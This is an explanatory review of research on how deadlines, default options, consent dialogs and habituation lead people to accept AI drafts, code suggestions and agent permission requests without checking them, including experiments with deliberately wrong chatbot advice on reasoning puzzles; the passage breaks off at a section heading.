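# How deadlines and interface design lead people to accept AI outputs before judging them

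## What it means to accept an output before judging it

AI tools for writing, programming and office work often produce a finished output that a person can take with a single action, such as pressing Tab in a code editor, clicking Approve in a dialog box, or hitting Send under a drafted message. Taking the output this way is accepting it, whether the person judged it first, meant to judge it afterwards, or never judged it. A log of the action records only that the person took the output, so we can't use it to tell these cases apart.

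A writer has a report due in ten minutes. An AI draft fills the screen, and under it is a large highlighted Accept button beside a small grey link for editing. The writer reads perhaps the first paragraph and clicks Accept. The deadline left less time for reading than the writer would otherwise have taken. The interface made accepting the draft the easiest thing to do, and would have done so even with nothing due. The deadline and the button can be changed independently, the first by a manager and the second by a designer.

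People who use coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf) describe the effects of deadlines and interface design separately. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee, imagining three hours left before a delivery, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result later, a habit known as deferred verification. Another had worried about the agent's requests for permission but "stopped caring" after similar ones kept arriving, without mentioning a deadline. In the survey, 33.6% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about such requests over time. The participants were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the study did not measure what anyone missed.

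An interface can also make a choice hard to notice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with AI suggestions that appeared in the editor automatically. Some participants did not see themselves as choosing whether to include the suggestions. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one said. A default is what happens if the user does nothing or takes the easiest action.

### The terms researchers use

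"Completion pressure" is a convenient phrase for the combined pressure of deadlines and interface design. It describes a situation and is not an established scientific construct. The related terms in the research are "automation bias", "overreliance" and "approval fatigue", but none of them means quite the same thing.

Automation bias, the oldest of these concepts, means letting an automated cue replace one's own checking. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can show the bias by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, or by acting on wrong advice. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Stuck on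 Suggestions* describes the findings on whether time pressure worsens the bias as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The term also appears in the EU's AI Act, which, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk AI systems reach their users in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of the bias.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that what looks like "complacency", a term the older literature often used, is often a more complicated process of deciding under uncertainty, which depends on the particular case, the operator's skills and the computer's design. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, tied complacency to workload: it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

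Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust, so a person can distrust a tool and still overrely on it. Because overreliance depends on the output being wrong, counting cases of it requires knowing the right answer. A writer who accepts a correct draft without reading it has not overrelied, although the same habit will lead them to accept the next incorrect one.

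Approval fatigue is a decline in people's attention to approval requests after they have received many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a coding agent's permission system, describes people who click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that security researchers use the same term. A large number of requests can cause approval fatigue even without a deadline.

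### Checking as a choice with a cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right, which would explain why a sensible person might skip a check. In five studies, 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Participants followed wrong suggestions more often when the mazes were harder to solve. On the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced this overreliance, because a path that ran through a wall was easy to spot. Overreliance was higher with a written list of turns, which takes more work to follow. Participants also overrelied more when a correct maze earned them $0.01 than when it earned $0.50.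 The mazes were low-stakes and some participants enjoyed them, so the direction of the effects is a better guide to office work than their size.

Vasconcelos and colleagues give no numerical rule, but a simple one in the same spirit makes the trade easier to see. Check the output if

p · d · (L − w·r) > w·t

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, and d is the chance that checking finds it. L is the number of minutes lost later if an error is missed, r is the number of minutes needed to correct an error now, and t is the number of minutes that checking takes. Finally, w is how much a minute is worth now relative to an ordinary minute. The left side is the expected benefit of checking, and the right side is the value of the time it takes.

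Suppose one draft in twenty contains a serious error (p = 0.05), a two-minute check (t = 2) finds it four times in five (d = 0.8), and a missed error wastes an hour later (L = 60). If correcting the error takes no time (r = 0) and there is no rush (w = 1), the check takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so it is slightly worthwhile. If a deadline makes each minute spent now worth 1.5 times as much (w = 1.5), the check uses the equivalent of 3 minutes to save 2.4 and is no longer worthwhile.

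If there is again no deadline but the correction takes 30 minutes (w = 1, r = 30), the benefit of checking falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × (60 − 30) = 1.2 minutes. This is less than the 2 minutes the check takes, so checking is not worthwhile here either. Skipping a check can therefore be reasonable with or without a deadline.

The deadline affects w, and the interface affects the other terms. A page that shows its sources lowers t, and a clumsy editing screen raises r. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied something close to r. In the study, 2,784 people were asked to check emissions figures, presented as AI suggestions, against tables from company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. The extra step made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the figure was wrong. Those who had to type in corrections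 made fewer of them and let more wrong figures stand, but they also raised fewer false alarms about correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%).

In the same experiment, d varied widely with the kind of error. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those where spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. At those rates, in the example with no deadline and no correction time, the benefit of checking is about 2.5 minutes for slips and 0.9 minutes for conceptual errors. A two-minute check is therefore worthwhile for slips but not for conceptual errors, unless the reviewer can find a better way of checking.

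The two experiments had different results when they offered bonuses for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus and found no meaningful effect. But only the most accurate 10% would receive it, whereas the maze experiment rewarded every correct answer. A bonus that participants were unlikely to win may not have made mistakes more costly.

The rule also doesn't specify whose minutes L includes. If an error wastes 60 minutes but only 20 of them are the writer's, the writer's benefit from checking is 0.8 minutes, and the writer will skip a check that the employer would want. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this mismatch formally. In the model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, while the institution has its own stake in the outcome. Although nobody in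 the model is biased or careless, workers who are poor at detecting errors can rationally delegate and verify nothing, which leaves the institution worse off than before it had the AI.

Huang and colleagues also add a time limit, which has an effect that a higher w does not capture. A tight enough limit rules out doing the task by hand. Some workers who would have preferred to do it themselves then accept the AI's work unchecked, because for them the benefit of verifying it doesn't justify the effort. The writer with ten minutes left, who no longer has time to write the report from scratch, is in much the same position.

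Everything so far assumes that people know p, and usually they do not. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a fuller version of the rule, in which the person also decides how long to keep checking. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed. The break-even error rate is then about 0.85%, and some checking is worthwhile only above that rate. To be 95% confident that a tool is below it, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them. In the report example, the break-even rate is about 4.2% when there is no deadline and no correction time. The same confidence would still require 71 error-free drafts, and few people have done any such audit before they click Accept.

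People who misjudge p, the tool's error rate, can lose time that doesn't show up when the task is timed. Lijo calculated the loss for a tool that errs often enough that even an overconfident person would do some checking. Someone who believes the tool errs ten times less often than it does will appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but will lose 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Someone who is ten times too suspicious will lose only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, which had to verify AI-drafted briefs against company filings. A reviewer told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test doesn't show whether people respond in the same way.

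The emissions experiment provides some indirect evidence about people. Participants who arrived with a favourable view of AI left more wrong figures uncorrected than sceptics did. The experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, so the link may have other causes. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to later answers, so this brief evidence of the AI's accuracy did not change how people checked.

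### Why acceptance rates cannot show carelessness

If skipping a check can be reasonable, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of shown outputs that people accept, whether the outputs are right or wrong. It is also weak evidence because a careful reviewer will accept most outputs when most of them are fine.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99% of the requests, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Even a 99% approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer was careful, because someone who refuses 10 requests at random has the same rate but stops an average of only 0.1 dangerous requests.

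Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes a 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. This may well be true, but the rate cannot establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

Knowing which outputs were wrong helps researchers identify overreliance, but it is not always enough. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or agreed with it. Under the paper's stricter definition, a person overrelies only if they start with the right answer and change it after seeing wrong advice, so researchers must record an answer before the advice appears. Chance agreement can also be mistaken for reliance. In the maze studies, a participant who ignored the AI and guessed among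 the four exits would still choose its wrong answer a quarter of the time.

Researchers usually tell careful reviewers from inattentive ones with seeded errors, mistakes they place in the output to see whether people catch them. Because the researchers know where the mistakes are, they can count each one a reviewer accepts as a miss, and the miss rate does not depend on how many harmless items surround them. In the example of the 1,000 requests, the perfect reviewer would catch every seeded error and the reviewer who reads nothing would catch none. The wrong emissions figures were seeded errors, and Anthropic used the same method when it replaced the command in one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one.

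The catch rate in such a test still depends on which errors the researchers plant. Beck and colleagues' participants would have looked like fairly good reviewers if all the planted errors had been digit slips, and very poor ones if all had been conceptual. The rate also depends on how common errors are, because people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep looking. Four of the last seven figures in that experiment were wrong, compared with one draft in twenty in the report example.

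## Preselected options and routine consent dialogs

Well before AI drafts existed, researchers studied how interfaces lead people to accept things, using organ-donor forms, pension plans, cookie notices and security warnings. Their experiments usually changed the form or dialog, not the time people had, so most results concern design.

### Why people keep the preselected option

In the simplest experiment on defaults, researchers ask the same question in two ways. On an opt-in form, people tick a box if they want to be organ donors, and on an opt-out form, they tick it if they don't. Someone who ignores the box becomes a donor only on the opt-out form. The default effect is the difference in the share of people who become donors under the two forms.

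Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three explanations for the effect, which can operate together:

- **Effort.** Keeping the preset option takes less work. Nobody has to click anything, and people may ask only whether the option is good enough instead of comparing it with the others.
- **Implied endorsement.** People may read the preset option as a recommendation from whoever designed the form. This would explain why defaults work less well on people who distrust the designer.
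- **Reference point.** People may treat the preset option as something they already have. They then judge the alternatives by what they would give up, and losses tend to weigh more than gains.

A single result rarely distinguishes between these explanations. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie notices on visitors to a German shopping site. When no boxes were ticked in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for every purpose. The others may have disliked tracking or not bothered with the boxes.

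Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, opt-out forms raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, they raised it by an average of about 27 percentage points.

Results varied widely around that average. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A designer who preselects an option therefore can't count on a 27-point gain.

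To look for the source of the variation, two trained coders rated how far each study's design was likely to involve effort, endorsement or a reference point. Effects were larger where the coders saw more endorsement or a stronger reference point, but the effort ratings made no significant difference. However, the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to switch, and none resembled the change in Chile, where opting out of organ donation once meant ticking a box and later required a notarized statement. Accounting for these ratings and other features of the studies reduced the 98% figure only to 92%.

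An average like this can be too high if studies that find no effect stay unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, the opposite. A standard correction for missing studies added eight estimated results and raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. Another check, Egger's test, showed no significant sign of bias, but it is less reliable when results vary this much, so the corrected figure is not clearly better than the original.

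Time limits seem to strengthen defaults. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) pooled four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, with four pilot experiments. They found that preselecting the desired behaviour had a bigger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. Some defaults still work without time pressure. Employees face no such time limit when they join a pension plan, yet one study cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues found them 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was automatic.

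### Consent dialogs that look familiar

A dialog can also steer people without preselecting anything, if it looks like something they always accept. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) reported a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The versions differed in, among other things, how politely the request was worded and whether the button labels suggested the decision was voluntary.

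Polite requests and voluntary-sounding buttons reduced consent in this experiment, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would increase it. Users were more likely to consent the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal terms people usually have to accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell also used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that politeness probably had a small positive effect, but that automatic responses outweighed it.

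Their explanation is that licence agreements had trained people to click through anything similar. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the look of the dialog, not how many licence agreements people had seen. Some users may have thought that a dialog resembling a licence agreement left them no choice.

Design can also encourage people to refuse. Bielova, Hary and colleagues (2024) tested six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the decline option substantially affected their decisions, contrary to earlier findings. The designs also influenced people's choices on neutral banners they saw later, which suggests that a habit formed in one dialog can carry over to the next.

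### How attention to repeated warnings fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured it with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. They scanned fifteen people on five consecutive days. Each day, the participants saw 260 images of software and security warnings for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the rest changed their appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling.

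As the warnings repeated within a session, activity fell in brain regions that process visual information. The average number of points on the screen where people's eyes rested also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Brain activity and eye movements both declined less for warnings that changed their appearance. Mixing new images with the repeated ones helped the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness.

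People who look at a warning less may still respond to it correctly, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store, and 102 students used it to install apps on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started.

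At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average and chose when to do the task, so the decline happened without frequent warnings or a tight time limit.

The students had learned which permissions to refuse, so the decline is unlikely to be due to difficulty judging the apps. Some may have stopped reading. Others may have noticed that the risky apps did them no harm and stopped worrying about the rule. But students in both groups in the study could have noticed this, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that the appearance of the warnings mattered.

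### Dialogs that direct attention to the important text

Changing how a warning looks doesn't show people which part to read. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs designed to do so. The researchers recruited people online to review games on several websites, one of which the researchers secretly ran. On that site, 2,277 people reached a fake installation dialog. It listed the software's publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

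The misspelling made almost no difference in the ordinary dialog, where 63% of people installed the software from "Microsoft" and 61% from "Miicr0s0ft". Other versions disabled the install button until an animation finished or the person interacted with the publisher's name, such as by swiping the mouse across it or retyping it. When people had to retype the name, 60% installed the software from "Microsoft" but only 32% from "Miicr0s0ft".

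Of the 96 people who had to retype the name "Miicr0s0ft" to install the software, 31 did so. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick the misspelled name out of a list, so they had evidently read it and gone ahead anyway. In earlier pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Slowing people down can also make them refuse harmless requests. In a smaller experiment, the dialog asked for permission to access files or store a cookie. An animation with a ten-second delay reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 19% and of the harmless one from 57% to 24%. The groups that saw the delay had fewer than 40 people each, so these figures are rough, but they give little sign that the delay helped people tell the two requests apart.

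Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tested whether people would still notice the important text after many repetitions. Participants clicked Yes on the same dialog repeatedly, usually for two and a half minutes. Then a line in the dialog changed to show that they could finish early by pressing No. The first time this line appeared, 14% of participants with the ordinary dialog pressed No. Between 44% and 74% did so with the versions that made people wait or interact with the text, and retyping was the most effective.

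People could dismiss the ordinary dialog faster, so they had usually seen it more often before the line changed. This extra exposure doesn't explain the gap, because in a group that saw the ordinary dialog just 22 times beforehand, about as often as people saw the slower versions, only 13% noticed the change. Annoyance may explain some of the gap, since people tired of waiting or retyping had more reason to try the No button as soon as it became available.

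Everyone in this experiment had seen the dialog many times, so the experiment could not show how much repetition had reduced the benefit. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated it and added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. The share also fell with some of the attention-directing designs, but not with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text that changed.

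The designs took extra time even when there was no danger. In the 2013 experiment, people took a median of 37 seconds to complete the swiping dialog the first time, and less than five seconds once they had learned how it worked. Even then, swiping added three or four seconds per dialog. Someone who saw 100 of these dialogs in a day would spend an extra five to seven minutes.

### What carries over to AI outputs

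Permission prompts from coding agents closely resemble these dialogs, so habituation is a reasonable explanation for approval fatigue. AI drafts and code suggestions are less similar because they can be right or wrong and are often useful, while a consent dialog offers little to evaluate. On an organ-donor form, neither answer is an error, so the default effect measures how far the form shifts people's choices. The 27-point average can't be used to estimate how often people will accept a wrong answer from an AI.

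Rejecting an AI output can also take much more work than changing a preselected option. On most forms, people can switch options in a second or two, but a writer who rejects an AI draft may have to write the report from scratch. Effort could therefore matter more for AI drafts than it appeared to in the meta-analysis, where switching was rarely difficult.

The security dialogs worked partly because their designers knew the warning sign would be in the publisher's name, so they could make people retype it. In a two-page AI draft, nobody knows in advance which sentence is wrong, and retyping the whole draft would defeat the purpose of using the tool. Even looking at the right sentence may not be enough. In the emissions experiment, people's whole task was to check the figures, and they still missed most of the conceptual errors. For errors like these, an interface has to help people think about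 the answer as well as notice it, which is what cognitive forcing functions are meant to do.

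## Reasoning puzzles with a 30-second limit

Most of the experiments on forms and dialogs changed the design and set no time limit. To see what a deadline does, researchers have to keep the screen the same and vary the time. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in the second of three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which people solved short reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI chatbot.

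### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2023) quotes one of the originals: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget and all 100 work at the same time.

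Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles of this kind and put a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same page. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

Study 1 had 359 participants and no time limit. The 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 could use one and opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Including the puzzles where they never opened it, they scored 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

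People followed the chatbot's wrong advice 79.8% of the time when they opened it, but that figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better guide. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, the whole 14.3-point drop came from those puzzles, where accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points. So for every 80 times people followed wrong advice, they got roughly 27 fewer puzzles right.

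### What the time limit changed

Of the 485 participants in Study 2, 228 were randomly assigned a 30-second countdown on each puzzle, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and worked alone on the other one as a baseline. "Frequent users" in the table are the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
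| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Opened the chatbot when they had it | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The countdown made the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy without the chatbot by about 14 points. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but people opened the chatbot slightly less often and followed it less often once they had. Multiplying the two rates roughly estimates how often people asked the chatbot and then used its answer. That share fell from about 43% to 34% when the chatbot was right and from about 40% to 36% when it was wrong, so these figures don't show that deadlines raise acceptance.

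One reason may be that using the chatbot saved participants little time. They had to type a question, wait for the reply, read it and type in an answer, all within the 30 seconds. Accepting AI output saves more time when a finished draft is already on the screen with an Accept button under it.

With the countdown, the follow rate fell by 13 points for right answers and by two points for wrong answers. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant (p = 0.10) and could easily be chance, so the results don't show whether time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The follow rates also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chatbot, and the countdown may have changed which puzzles those were.

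Timeouts make the figures harder to interpret. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if the participant ran out of time, as is common. The 14-point fall in accuracy therefore includes both errors by people who reasoned badly and timeouts by people who were still reasoning. If timeouts also count as not following the chatbot, someone who read its answer but didn't finish typing would look like someone who rejected it.

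Suppose 16% of the timed attempts with the chatbot ended in a timeout, and the follow rates count these as not following the advice. Among people who submitted an answer, the follow rate for right advice would then be about 80%, the same as without a limit. For wrong advice it would be about 86%, well above the 74.6% without a limit. If there were no timeouts, both rates fell under the limit. The published percentages therefore don't show whether the deadline made people more or less likely to accept wrong answers.

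Two of Shaw and Nave's analyses give different figures for the timed group, which hints that timeouts did matter. One analysis pooled all three studies and sorted the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected the advice and answered correctly in 6.2% of these cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8%. They followed it in the remaining 80%, compared with 72.3% in Study 2's own figures. For the untimed group in Study 3 that received payment and feedback, the two analyses agree almost exactly (57.9% and 57.7%). If the analyses treated timeouts differently, that would explain why only the timed group's figures differ, though there may be other reasons.

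The pooled analysis is also the best evidence that time pressure increases reliance. The estimated odds of following wrong advice rather than successfully overriding it were 3.19 times as high under the time limit. But the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 1.03 to 9.88, and the comparison leaves out people who rejected the advice but failed to solve the puzzle, a group that grew by about eight percentage points under the limit. Successful overrides fell by about 12 points, partly because the puzzles were harder to solve in 30 seconds. Rejections overall, successful or not, fell only from about 24% to 20%.

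ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady*, a Czech television report on the research, said a short time limit made participants rely on the AI even more. The pooled odds ratio gives this claim some support, but Study 2's follow rates do not.

### Why frequent users gained and lost

Under the time limit, frequent users solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants working alone solved 32.6%.

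These figures give a rough break-even point for how reliable a chatbot must be to be worth using. If it is right with probability q, a frequent user under the time limit can expect to solve a share of the puzzles equal to

0.713q + 0.121(1 − q)

This exceeds the 32.6% baseline once q is above about 35%. Without a time limit, the threshold is about 44%. A deadline can therefore make a fairly unreliable chatbot worth consulting, because people's own answers get worse too. The calculation is only approximate, since frequent users chose to use the chatbot and might have done better or worse alone than other participants.

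Shaw and Nave describe the AI as a buffer against time pressure when it is right. The time limit lowered scores by 17.5 points among people who used the chatbot once or never, and by 8.7 points among frequent users whose chatbot was correct. This comparison is weak because the researchers randomly assigned the time limit but not how often people used the chatbot.

### What payment and feedback did

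Study 3 removed the countdown and instead used bonuses and feedback to encourage care. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

People with payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become suspicious of all the chatbot's advice. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Their accuracy without the chatbot rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so much of the improvement may have come from working harder on the puzzles.

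The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Two later experiments varied the two separately, using different questions.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether feedback affects how readily people accept an AI assistant's answers. In one experiment, students either discussed five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an assistant or received a short hint from it. The assistant was either always right or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. Among students who had conversations and saw the correct answer after each one, 21% changed their minds if the assistant had been wrong before, compared with 67% if it had been right.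 Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feedback made a large difference even though the students earned nothing extra for being right.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was harder to learn about because it was right and wrong at random. Participants could learn from feedback that it made mistakes, but not which answers to reject. In two earlier experiments, which used questions the students were unsure about, Jones and colleagues included an assistant that was right half the time. It persuaded 80% of students who had received feedback and 88% of those who had not. The two groups took part at different times, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that feedback alone helps less when an assistant's errors are unpredictable.

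Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of paying people for accuracy. They asked about small visual details in films, which their chatbot almost always got wrong, and let people decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 participants, some people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and saw a reminder of this before every question. Among those who could ask the chatbot, the stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. The stakes made no difference to accuracy among those without a chatbot, which suggests that the improvement came from relying on the AI less. Even with money at stake, people with the chatbot got fewer answers right than people without it, who got about 27% right.

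Payment and feedback can therefore each reduce reliance on wrong advice, and both probably contributed to the result in Study 3. The payment result also fits the maze experiment, where larger rewards reduced overreliance.

### Is it "cognitive surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call the behavior in their experiments "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool a specific task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but still direct the reasoning themselves.

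The experiments recorded people's answers, which only imperfectly show how they reached them. The pooled analysis counts following a wrong answer from the chatbot as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Someone who worked through the widget puzzle, got 100 minutes and then saw that the chatbot agreed would therefore count as surrendering. A person who distrusted the chatbot and solved the puzzle unaided would count as offloading, even though they delegated none of the work. People who copied a right answer without thinking fit the definition of surrender well, but they are in neither group.

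Another objection is that deferring to a usually reliable source is sensible. Levy made a version of this argument about the original test, before these experiments. He suggests that some people fail because they accept a misleading hint in the puzzles' wording. Most of what we know comes from accepting what others tell us, so such failures need not be irrational. In his example, a detective with misleading evidence can reasonably identify the wrong culprit.

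A chatbot's answer is a far more explicit hint, and participants had good reason to take it. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results from Hagendorff and colleagues, who in 2023 gave 150 questions of this type to people and to several AI models. ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and people 38%. By the rule in the first section, someone who expected such accuracy would have little reason to check the answer. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments seem to have begun with similar expectations, because they relied heavily on the AI from the first question and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes.

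Deferring to the chatbot raised average accuracy in Study 2, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Without a time limit, participants got 51.9% right with the chatbot available and 46.9% when they worked alone. With a time limit, they got 38.9% and 32.6%. They gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice, since the chatbot's wrong answers were often the ones they would have given anyway.

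Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their film questions rule out this defence, because deferring to a chatbot that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation. But their participants didn't know it was so unreliable. Whether it was reasonable for them to trust it depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand, as it does for Levy's detective.

The defence is weaker where people could easily have checked the answer or had already seen the chatbot fail. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw says that people can verify the puzzle answers "pretty easily". This is true of the widget puzzle once someone thinks to check it, but perhaps not for everyone. Levy cites a multiple-choice version of the test in which people missed the right answer 27% of the time, even without the tempting wrong answers among the options.

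In Study 3, feedback showed participants that the chatbot's answers were often wrong, and they could earn money by getting the puzzles right, yet they still followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time. On average, the chatbot no longer helped them, as they got 63.3% right with it and 64.2% without it. In Study 1, where there was no feedback, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by 11.7 points but their accuracy by only about five.

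Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and Nave adds in the Capitol Forum interview that it makes sense when the AI is right. In their experiments, people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, and many people kept following it after seeing it make mistakes. The results don't show that these people had stopped thinking, though the word "surrender" suggests it.

### How far the results apply

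The chatbot's wrong advice was probably unusually persuasive on these puzzles because it matched the answer people were inclined to give. An error in a report or in code may lack that appeal, and a reader who notices it may reject it at once. But the puzzles are also easier to check than most office work, because they are short and have definite answers.

The chatbot in Study 3 was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would normally tolerate in a tool they kept using, so participants saw frequent evidence that it was unreliable. With a tool that is wrong once in 50 answers, the same feedback would mostly confirm that it works, so people might override its rare mistakes less than 42.3% of the time. None of the three studies tested this.

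GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, but its age matters less here than in a test of AI ability because the researchers chose its answers. A newer model might explain the wrong answer more convincingly, and people may now expect chatbots to be right more often. The explanation can matter a lot. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with confidently held answers, a conversation with the AI changed 42% of minds, while a one-line hint with no reasons changed 17%.

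Experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues support the broader finding that people often follow wrong AI advice, and extend that finding to other kinds of questions. Neither group varied how much time people had, so neither tested whether the results of the 30-second countdown would replicate.

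## Other experiments that put AI advice under a clock

In the 30-second puzzle experiment, people had to open a chatbot and type a question to get its advice, and the countdown made them slightly less likely to do so. Other researchers have put the AI's answer directly on the screen. Some found that a clock made people follow the answer more, while others found the reverse or found that the effect depended on when the advice appeared.

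### Advice before or after a first answer

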